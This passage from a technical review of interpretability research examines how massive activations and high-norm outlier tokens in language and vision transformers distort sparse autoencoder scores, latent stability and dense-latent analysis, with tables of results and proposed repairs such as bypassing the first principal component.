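**The evidence is mixed on whether high-norm tokens hold little local and much global information.** Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, even in the small DINOv2 model, which served as a comparison. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary tokens, then for outliers.

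| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5%; 7.6% | 337; 926 | 50.0%; 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8%; 8.2% | 573; 984 | 59.2%; 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5%; 7.1% | 801; 1,506 | 69.2%; 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1%; 19.2% | 383; 522 | 55.6%; 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 19.4%; 13.4% | 3,945; 3,687 | 74.1%; 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8%; 100% | 3,826; 5,132 | 69.3%; 63.5% |

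In DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, outlier tokens were worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels and better for classification, as the original study had found. They clearly contained less position information only in DINOv2, because even ordinary tokens contain little in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. PVT's outliers were worse for classification, but their position could be predicted perfectly, which would happen if they always occurred in the same place.

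**Registers remove the artifacts without harming performance.** Baxevanakis and colleagues could test this only in DINOv2, the one family with released versions that include registers. With registers, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points at all four model sizes, and the attention maps became clean. For DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, the only evidence is still the original study's training runs. No one has tested registers in Swin or PVT, where outliers seem to carry different information.

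### Fixed dimensions, moving positions

In both language and vision models, massive activations occupy a few fixed dimensions, have nearly constant values and come from a few feed-forward neurons. They tend to appear later in vision models, around layer 13 of 24 in CLIP and layer 17 of 24 in DINOv2, compared with layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B.

High-norm outliers in vision transformers differ from those in language models mainly in where they occur. The causal mask distinguishes the first token of a text, but nothing distinguishes one patch of an image, so which patches become outliers has to depend partly on content. Identifying redundant patches may take several layers, which would explain why the outliers first appear at a later layer than in language models.

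A table of averages indexed by position therefore works for the first token of a text but not for high-norm patches. The top left patch may be an outlier in one photograph and show part of a face in the next. Subtracting a constant requires first finding the outliers in each image, for example by their norms or by the activations of the register neurons. The subtraction still can't restore what the patch originally showed. A trained or test-time register keeps the outlier at a fixed position and leaves the image patches intact.

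## How massive activations distort sparse autoencoders

In most language models, replacing the massive activations with averages does not harm the predictions. A component this simple should be easy for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to represent, and SAEs do reconstruct it almost perfectly. But Delisle and Tan show that this makes an SAE's score far better than its reconstruction of everything else would justify. They also show that SAEs from different training runs represent the component with different latents, which rank among the most important in their dictionaries.

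### Ten language models, several dictionaries each

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs, with at most 64 active latents per token, on the middle layers of ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two LLaMA3.1 models, two Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-7B. For most models they trained five SAEs on the same 5 million token activations, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

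They subtracted the mean activation before training, but this leaves the spikes in place, so PC1 still held 70 to 99.9% of the variance.

The study measures each latent's importance and whether it is shared across seeds. A latent's importance is how much zeroing it raises the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A latent counts as shared if the dictionary from a run with another seed contains a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7.

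One would expect important latents to recur more often than others, since the model and its data should determine them more tightly.

### How a good score hides a poor reconstruction

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance V. PC1 is at right angles to everything outside it, so both the error and the variance split into two parts that add up. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the part along PC1 has variance wV and the content outside it has variance (1 − w)V. Each part's error is its variance times its own FVU:

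total error = wV · (FVU on PC1) + (1 − w)V · (content FVU)

Dividing by V gives

total FVU = w · (FVU on PC1) + (1 − w) · (content FVU)

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 so well that it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term is therefore close to zero, and the content FVU is about 1/(1 − w) times the total FVU.

In Qwen2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so 1 − w is 0.00112. The SAEs had a total FVU of 0.00037, so they explained 99.96% of the variance. Their content FVU was 0.33, about 890 times as high. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and nothing else would have a total FVU of 0.00112 and would still explain 99.89% of the variance.

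| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Sharing, all latents | Sharing, 50 most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 62.4% | 4.0% |
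| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 58.1% | 92.0% |

The total score can't even rank SAEs across models. Qwen2.5-7B has the best total FVU in the table and the worst content FVU.

### One signal, many decompositions

The low sharing rates in the last column arise because, as explained earlier, a TopK SAE can split a signal along one line between many different pairs of latents. An example shows why such latents also appear important. Suppose the SAE reconstructs 10v, where v is the unit vector along PC1, from two unit directions at 60 degrees on either side of v:

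d₊ = 0.5v + 0.866u
d₋ = 0.5v − 0.866u

where u is any unit vector at right angles to v. If both latents have an activation of 10, the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly 10v.

If we delete one of the two latents, the other contributes 5v + 8.66u, so the error is 5v − 8.66u. Its squared length is 25 + 75 = 100, and 75 of this lies along u, a direction absent from the original signal. By squared error, deleting one latent is therefore as damaging as deleting both, which also leaves an error of 100, all of it along v. The squared error from deleting one latent grows at wider angles, and is about 829 when the directions are 80 degrees from v.

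A second training run may produce a different vector u′, at right angles to both u and v. The second run's two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with those of the first, below the 0.7 needed to count as shared, even though both runs reconstruct the signal perfectly. Delisle and Tan prove that two exact solutions for a signal along a single line can use arbitrarily dissimilar directions.

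An L1 penalty discourages such pairs because their activations sum to 20 here (10/cos θ at an angle θ), compared with 10 for a single latent along v.

### Important latents that do not recur

In five models (GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match. Important latents also lacked matches more often than ordinary ones in both LLaMA3.1 models, but by a smaller margin. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, important latents were more likely to have a match, as expected. Pythia-70M showed no difference between important and ordinary latents.

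The problem is confined to the top of the ranking. Over a whole dictionary, importance and recurrence correlate weakly and positively in every model, between 0.11 and 0.19. In GPT-2, the sharing rate was 5.5% for the top 50 latents but 45.8% for the top 150. But researchers commonly work from the top of such rankings, for instance when tracing which latents take part in a computation.

To identify the latents responsible, Delisle and Tan measured each one's alignment with PC1, defined as the squared cosine between the two directions. The latents in the 60-degree example have an alignment of 0.25. Real latents with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the ordinary rate. Those in a middle range, which started at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. Delisle and Tan call them tiles, because together they cover PC1. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of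 the latents that ever fire, but their share of total importance was 2 to 66 times what their number would suggest. The few latents with an alignment of 0.6 or more recurred in every run, as the single solution along v should.

The example also implies that deleting a tile does harm mainly by breaking a cancellation. Deleting only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1 tests this, because it leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, this alone produced 97.5% of the damage. The share was lowest in LLaMA3.1-8B, at 71%. A tile's high importance therefore mostly reflects how one dictionary happens to divide up PC1, and is weak evidence about what the language model computes.

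The method of removing a latent also affects the sharing rate. When Delisle and Tan replaced each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same latent, instead of zeroing it, the sharing rate of the top 50 latents was 83.0% in GPT-2 but still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, leaving the first token of each text out of the importance calculation raised the rate from 5.5% to 70.0% without any retraining. This agrees with the earlier finding that PC1 loses its dominance in GPT-2 once the first position is excluded.

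### Penalties and other sparsity rules

If the instability occurs because TopK does not penalize the size of activations, adding a small penalty on size should remove it. Delisle and Tan added one to the GPT-2 SAEs and kept everything else the same. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the average number of active latents fell only from 64.00 to 63.47 and the content FVU from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

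This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the penalty raised the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to 1,307 per run, whereas the example would suggest a single aligned latent. Partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, though most of them now recurred across runs. The proof covers a signal that lies on one line and occurs alone, but in real activations PC1 is mixed with content. The penalty seems to make every run divide the mixture in nearly the same way.

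Starting one latent exactly along PC1, without a penalty, also helped. It reduced the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%, but worsened the content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165. Doubling the dictionary size left 64 tiles, so the problem is not a shortage of latents.

Other common training rules gave mixed results. BatchTopK shares one budget of active latents across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. With both, top-50 sharing was between 9.5 and 33% in the five worst-affected models. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, ranged from 11 to 87% in the same models and were sensitive to their settings. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 increased top-50 sharing from 15 to 77%. For SAEs with ordinary ReLU and an L1 penalty, it was 95 to 100% in all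 eight models tested, so the reversal doesn't occur under that rule.

### Removing PC1 and adding it back

The repair that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, works with any sparsity rule:

1. Compute v, the unit vector along PC1, and the mean activation μ.
2. For each token, compute the number c = v · (x − μ).
3. Train the SAE on what remains, x − μ − cv.
4. Add cv and μ back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

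This treats the large component as a known direction but not as a constant, because each token has its own value of c. Each token is therefore represented by c in addition to its 64 active latents.

For an existing SAE, it takes less work to leave all latents with an alignment of 0.01 or more out of the importance ranking. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9% of latents and changes nothing else. The table compares top-50 sharing under the two methods. Its last two columns give the improvements from bypass. Added loss is the rise in the language model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the real activation.

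| Model | Standard | Aligned latents excluded | Bypass | Reduction in content FVU | Reduction in added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
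| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Both methods largely restore the expected link between importance and recurrence, but they improve reconstruction only slightly, except in Qwen2.5-7B. This may be because of how the standard SAEs used their 64 active latents on ordinary tokens. They used 27 on PC1-aligned directions in Qwen2.5-7B, but only about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B. On spike tokens, they used about 63 on these directions in all three models examined.

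Subtracting the mean may explain the 27. The mean contains a share of the spikes, so subtracting it shifts every ordinary token in the opposite direction along PC1. The reported errors imply an offset of roughly 285 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the rest of an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 65. In GPT-2 the offset is only about 43. The SAE's bias could in principle absorb the offset, but at the learning rate used, 20,000 training steps can move a bias entry by only about 6.

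Part of the gain from bypass comes from its extra number, c. With only 63 active latents plus c, the improvement in content FVU was between 68 and 80% of its original size in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and 99.4% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Removing one direction seems to be enough. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 principal components gave rates between 74% and 90%. Removing PC1 makes no difference where PC1 is weak. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 already recurred before it was removed.

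### Are the repaired latents more useful?

Recurrence matters only if the latents that recur are also more useful for analysis. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe what each of the 100 most important latents responds to, and had another use the description to predict where the latent fires. Bypass raised the average score in Pythia-1.4B from 0.551 to 0.732, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores also rose in GPT-2, the other Pythia models tested and Qwen2.5-7B.

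The scores fell from 0.835 to 0.742 in LLaMA3.1-8B and from 0.800 to 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the tiles fire almost only on the start marker. A latent that does this is very easy to describe, so the standard dictionary's higher score there may come partly from latents that aren't useful to explain.

Another test checked whether editing five latents could switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With latents from the standard top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-7B. With bypass, it worked in 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of cases, respectively. Excluding aligned latents gave 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, so retraining had no consistent advantage. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 64 to 65% with every method.

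The two kinds of dictionary worked equally well for classifying texts by topic, sentiment or emotion. With the 20 most informative latents, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model. The classifier uses the latents that best predict the label, so tiles rarely affect its accuracy.

### Released dictionaries and the role of normalization

Analysts often use SAEs that others have trained and released. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several of these collections. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, 1.5 for a set of Pythia SAEs and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median was between 1.02 and 1.05, so their published scores are hardly inflated.

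Normalization explains much of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every token's activation to the same length before encoding it, so a spike token can't dominate the variance. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 in the normalized space and 10.9 in the original space.

Normalization corrects the score but does not necessarily improve the reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 SAEs on vectors scaled to length 1, the content FVU in the original space was 0.138, compared with 0.137 for the standard method. In Qwen2.5-7B, a similar rescaling worsened it from 0.323 to 0.474.

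Qwen Scope left the longest activations out of training. The resulting SAEs work well on ordinary tokens but fail badly on the rest. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, one SAE had a content FVU of 178 over all tokens, far worse than always guessing the mean. Excluding the longest 0.8% of activations lowered the FVU to 0.25 and the ratio to 1.03. Leaving these tokens out of training is reasonable if an analyst never applies the SAE to them, but the SAE's output can't replace the real activations across a whole text.

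The ratio also depends on text length. A released Pythia-160M SAE had a ratio of 8.1 on 128-token texts, 3.0 on 512-token texts and 1.5 on 2,049-token texts, presumably because the first position is a smaller share of a longer text. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they come from texts of similar length.

### DINOv2 with and without registers

The same distortion appears in vision transformers, and registers remove it. Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch vectors from layer 8 of the base DINOv2 model.

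| DINOv2, base | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| No registers, PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.333 |
| Test-time register | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Registers raise total FVU more than 30-fold because they remove a component that was making it misleadingly low. The total FVU with registers is close to the true content error. The content FVUs with and without registers are not strictly comparable, since moving the outliers also changes the variance outside PC1.

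Bypass helped less here than in the language models. It improved the content FVU only slightly, and the share of all latents that recurred fell from 28.8% to 16.6%. This share fell to 15.9% with trained registers as well. Some of the recurrence in the standard SAE may have come from PC1, if many latents' directions overlapped heavily with it.

The experiment used only 512 training images, all from CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs. It also found patches with norms up to 57 times the median in a base-sized model, where earlier studies had reported no high-norm patches. Those studies may have missed them because they looked at the final output, or the smooth areas in enlarged small photographs may produce more of them.

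### Latents that never fire

A value that is large on every token, like the one in LLaDA-8B, instead causes latents to die. In the extreme case described earlier, nearly all of them are dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* also derives how many die when the offset is more moderate.

Let μ be the mean activation and w the encoder direction of one latent. Before training, the latent's input is

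w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token and the second varies. The paper defines γ as the length of μ divided by the length of σ, the list of standard deviations in each dimension. For a random direction w, the constant part is typically about γ times as large as the varying part. If it is very negative, no token can lift the sum above zero. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest upward fluctuation is about 4.26 standard deviations, which gives

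share of latents that can never be positive = Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At γ = 1 the share is about 0.001%, at γ = 5 it is 20%, and at γ = 10 it is 33%. It can't exceed one half, because half of all random directions point towards μ.

TopK is stricter because a latent must also rank among the k highest on at least one token. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the formula becomes Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ), which gives 94% at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 10.

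γ predicted the share of dead latents at the start of training across 454 combinations of model and layer, using models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation was 0.89 for latents that lose the TopK competition and 0.82 for those that are never positive.

An SAE can learn to subtract μ through its bias, but only slowly. In simulations with γ of 30 or more, the bias had covered only 50 to 70% of the distance to μ after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead. Setting the bias to the mean before training starts fixes this. In ESM3, a protein model, it reduced the share of dead latents at the start from 83% to nearly zero. A centered dictionary of 2,048 latents then captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered dictionary four times as large.

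Centering failed in one model, Evo1, which processes genomes. After centering, 73% of its latents were still dead at the start because four of the 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, and only latents aligned with those four could rank high enough to activate. Whitening, which rescales all components to equal variance, solved this. Delisle and Tan also tried whitening on Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced the content error by 39.4%, about as much as bypass did, but more than doubled the total error.

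Massive activations in the narrow sense, meaning spikes on a few tokens, are probably not the main cause of dead latents. The derivation concerns dimensions that are large on every token, which the paper distinguishes from such spikes. In GPT-2, γ is below 1, and all the language models in the study could support SAEs without dead latents. The two failures also need separate remedies, since PC1 was still dominant after Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean.

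### Latents that respond to length

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, question the scoring rule that determines which latents fire in an SAE. A standard encoder takes the inner product of the activation x with each latent's direction w, which equals |w||x| cos(x, w). Making a token's activation 100 times longer therefore multiplies every latent's score by 100, whatever the activation's direction. In most current language models, normalization removes this difference in length before the next block processes the activation. They found that swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping the lengths.

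Their alternative is

score = e^b · |x|^a · cos(x, w) + bias

with a and b learned in training and x measured from the decoder bias. If a = 1 this is the usual inner product, and if a = 0 length plays no part. Starting from 0, a settled at about 0.26 in Qwen3-8B, so a vector 100 times longer raises the score only about 3.3-fold. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

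A standard SAE and a version that gives each latent its own exponent reconstructed activations equally well, each explaining about 77% of the variance. But when a classifier could use only the single best latent for each of eight tasks, its accuracy was 66.7% with the standard SAE and 81.3% with the other version.

Only 13.4% of the standard SAE's active latents had a counterpart in the cosine dictionary that fired on the same tokens and pointed in a similar direction. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the unmatched latents mainly encode vector length, since 86% of their nonzero activations fell on the longest quarter of vectors. The lack of a counterpart is weak evidence by itself, because even two runs of an identical SAE share only about half of their latents. The unmatched latents were also not obviously meaningless, since descriptions written by a language model were accurate for about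 20% of latents in both dictionaries.

On that longest quarter of vectors, the standard SAE's output was 9.5 times as long as the real activation, but its overall score was no worse. Naihin and Stambler explain that the overall score divides the error by a much larger variance. Massive activations are a likely source of that variance, since the first principal component accounts for 99.1% of the variance at the same layer of the base version of Qwen3-8B.

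Cosine scoring lowered accuracy on sentiment by 3.5 percentage points, and its overall gain in Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 points. Its advantage disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use standard layer normalization. A vector's length can still correlate with something an analyst wants to detect, even if the model makes little use of it.

### Error and instability that remain

Bypass corrects the score and the ranking but leaves most of the content error. After bypass, SAEs still left 11 to 28% of the content variance unexplained in the nine models where content FVU was measured. In GPT-2, bypass lowered content FVU from 0.141 to 0.137, so massive activations had caused only about 2% of it. Increasing the SAE's capacity reduced the error more. In the ten-seed GPT-2 experiment, where the standard SAE had a content FVU of 0.149, doubling the dictionary lowered it to 0.131, and allowing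 128 active latents lowered it to 0.113.

The SAEs still describe the content much better than principal components do. Not counting PC1, 64 principal components left 34 to 74% of the content variance unexplained. Choosing the 64 largest components separately for each token left 21 to 64%.

The repair also does not make dictionaries as a whole stable. Between 44 and 68% of all latents recurred after bypass. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure rose from 47.8 to 61.4%, but in GPT-2 it fell from 46.6 to 44.3%. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a sizable unstable group of latents in every TopK setting it tested, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. Extending SAE training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens did not remove this group. Allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but made a larger share of latents unstable.

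In SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights, the stable group nearly vanished, so stable latents seem to reflect something the model has learned. Unstable latents may also reflect something real. According to Delisle and Tan, the same study found that the subspaces spanned by the latents largely recur even when the individual latents do not. The pair of directions around v behaves this way, since v lies in the plane of every such pair, whichever u a run ends up with. Part of the remaining instability may therefore arise in the same way, with different runs arriving at different but equivalent directions in parts of the activation that contain no massive values.

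## Always-active latents and what sparse methods leave out

Most SAE latents are active on very few tokens, but SAE dictionaries also tend to contain some that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. These dense latents might be artifacts of SAE training, copies of the bias-like component behind spikes and sinks, or real signals that are almost always active in the language model. The evidence suggests that several groups of them reflect real signals, but more than half of all dense latents are still unexplained.

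### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. They used the dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with the usual 10% threshold. To find out where density comes from, they also trained TopK SAEs of their own on a billion tokens of web text:

1. Train an SAE on layer 25, the model's last (counting from zero), and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
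2. Set the part of each activation inside that subspace to zero, and train a new SAE on the rest.
3. As a control, repeat step 2 with the subspace of an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the control, at both dictionary sizes tested. If the training method made some latents dense regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned another set of them. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents either, which settled within about the first 100,000 steps and then stayed level.

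The retraining test shows that density depends on something in the activations, but a training fault that occurs only with a particular kind of input would give the same result. For example, TopK training produced the unstable latents that Delisle and Tan found, yet these also largely disappeared when they removed PC1. The test therefore can't show that each dense latent matches a signal the model uses. It also covers only the last layer, which has more dense latents than the middle layers, some of them of different kinds.

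### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and taking the highest product for each latent. Two latents with similarities of −0.95 in both would score 0.90. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and with both TopK and JumpReLU.

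In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives the pairs from the training objective. Suppose an SAE has to represent one variable x exactly, with a small L1 penalty. Its activations can't be negative, so the penalty is proportional to |x − b|, where b is the SAE's bias. The average penalty is lowest when b is the median of x.

If x takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, the bias that minimizes total activation is the median, 3. One latent then represents 4 and 5, another pointing the opposite way represents 1 and 2, and the activations add up to 6. A bias of 1 would need only one latent, but the activations would add up to 10. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 10, the median is 0 and a single latent is best. A variable that is at its minimum more than half the time gets one latent, and any other gets an opposed pair. Either way, each latent is active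 at most half the time, which matches the observed upper limit of about 50%.

On this account, the language model produces the dense signal and the SAE splits it into two latents. An analyst can undo the split by subtracting one latent's activation from the other's, which gives a signed coefficient on a known vector. So a signal can be present on every token and still be as easy to decompose as a single direction.

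However, the derivation depends on the L1 penalty, so it doesn't explain why pairs also form under TopK. There, an always-present variable takes up one of the k places on nearly every token, whether one latent represents it or two.

The two ends of a direction need not have opposite meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains latents that can take both positive and negative values. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely say how a latent's two signs were opposed, although the signs had opposing effects on the model in interventions. Few of the strongest latents used both signs. In the middle of Pythia-1B's residual stream, 5 of the top 64 did. These latents were not selected for density, so the result may not fully apply to dense pairs.

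Dense signals don't form opposed pairs under every method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features of a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of feed-forward blocks from their input. Six had plausible interpretations, mostly involving syntax or punctuation, such as line breaks or commas. None formed an opposed pair. Even the two with the most complementary meanings, one marking places where a sentence could end and the other places where it was unlikely to, had a similarity of only −0.14. A transcoder's features describe transformations, and there is no reason for these to come in exact opposites. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

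### Six classes of dense latent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes with automated tests, using cutoffs that they describe as reasonable choices for illustration.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
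| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that least affect the output scores |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts when the latent fires, with a score (AUC) above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 |

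**Principal-component latents** are the closest link to massive activations. One opposed pair consistently reconstructed most of PC1, but the other dense latents had little of their length along PC1, or even within the first five principal components. Delisle and Tan similarly found two latents closely aligned with PC1 in their Gemma-2-2B dictionary, but at most one in each of their other nine models. Most dense latents are therefore not copies of PC1, the component that dominates the variance.

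A spike on the first token also can't produce a dense latent by itself, because a latent that fires only on that token is active on just 0.1% of tokens in a 1,024-token text. A PC1 latent could still become dense if the SAE's bias leaves an offset on ordinary tokens, as seemed to happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

Some dense latents point along the SAE's bias, b_dec. They are better candidates for a learned constant, since they only lengthen or shorten a vector that the SAE already adds. If such a latent had nearly the same activation on every token, an analyst could fold it into b_dec. But its direction and how often it fires don't show how much its activation varies.

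**Position latents** vary with the input. In 5,000 texts, activations along their directions rose or fell with the distance from a boundary. Latents for sentences and paragraphs were most common before layer 10, while those for the start of the text occurred throughout the model. In one example, a paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks added only for formatting, which suggests that it tracks real paragraphs. Predicting periods and line breaks requires this information at every token, which is a good reason for these latents to be dense.

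**Meaningful-word latents** are mostly in the early layers. Many of them score about 0.8 on the part-of-speech test, where chance is 0.5. Like the evidence for position latents, this is correlational and doesn't show that later layers use the signal.

**Alphabet latents** raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens that start with a given letter. Layer 25 had 114 of them, 21 of which were dense. Those 21 made up about 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the layer had roughly 105 dense latents among some 16,000. Each dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens, so a token activates at least ten of them on average.

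**Nullspace latents** have the clearest effect on the model's output. A language model's last matrix turns the final vector into a score for each vocabulary item. Some directions hardly affect these scores even though they hold much of the vector's length. Only 0.4% of latents at layer 25 passed the nullspace test, but three-quarters of those were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

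Sun, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the residual stream's component along each of these directions with a fixed value taken from the SAE's bias. For some latents, this changed the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) far more than the same replacement did for 50 random latents. For one pair, entropy fell, but it fell much less when the researchers held the normalization divisor at its original value. The model therefore seems to use this pair to lengthen the residual stream vector, so that normalization shrinks the other entries and makes the predictions less confident.

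A massive activation shrinks the other entries in the same way. But this pair's activation varies from token to token and correlates strongly with entropy, so it can't be treated as a constant. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that some may carry an attention-sink signal, but did not test this.

**Context-binding latents** are active over long stretches of text and seem to mark the current topic, so the same latent can mark different topics in different texts. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the model uses the pair's directions, the researchers removed the pair's component from the last token, added a vector towards one side, and let the model continue the text. Another language model then judged which side's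 earlier passages the continuation resembled.

For several pairs, steering usually moved the continuation towards the intended topic. The judge found 2 to 5% of continuations unclear when the example passages came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The direction may work like a pointer whose meaning depends on the text. It could also have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to describe, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues say is difficult to rule out.

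More than half of the dense latents fit none of the classes. Some may be noisy mixtures of sparse signals. Others may be arbitrary combinations of real dense signals, because latents that are often active together can span the right subspace without pointing along the model's own directions. Dorrell's analysis supports this second possibility by showing that two features that are never off at the same time are unstable in an optimal dictionary if their directions are closely aligned.

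### Tokens left out of training

Some SAE developers, such as Qwen Scope's, leave out the tokens that carry massive activations. Delisle and Tan note that Qwen Scope's developers didn't specify their cutoff, but the exact value may matter little. At the early and middle layers tested, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm each removed about 0.8% of activations, so these tokens are well separated from the rest by norm.

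Leaving out only the first token is simpler but doesn't work for every model. It stops PC1 from dominating in LLaMA3.1-8B but not in Qwen2.5-7B, where large values also occur later in the text.

An SAE trained this way has no latents for the sink tokens, so it can't show which tokens have become sinks or what their vectors contain beyond the large values. It still has to represent the sinks' effect on ordinary tokens, because attention blocks add the sinks' value vectors to each token in amounts that depend on how much that token attends to them.

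### Attention patterns held fixed in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is meant to show how latents combine to produce an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward blocks. For each prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, and these contributions are drawn as a graph.

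The graph shows what information a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended where it did. In the gate formula for a head with a sink, the graph treats g, the share of attention that goes to other tokens, as a fixed number. If the other tokens would contribute 10 units to some feature without the sink, the graph shows a contribution of 9 when g is 0.9 and 0.5 when g is 0.05, but it doesn't show why g differs. A head that is dormant on prose, like the one in LLaMA2-7B that is active on code, would hardly appear in the graph of a prose prompt.

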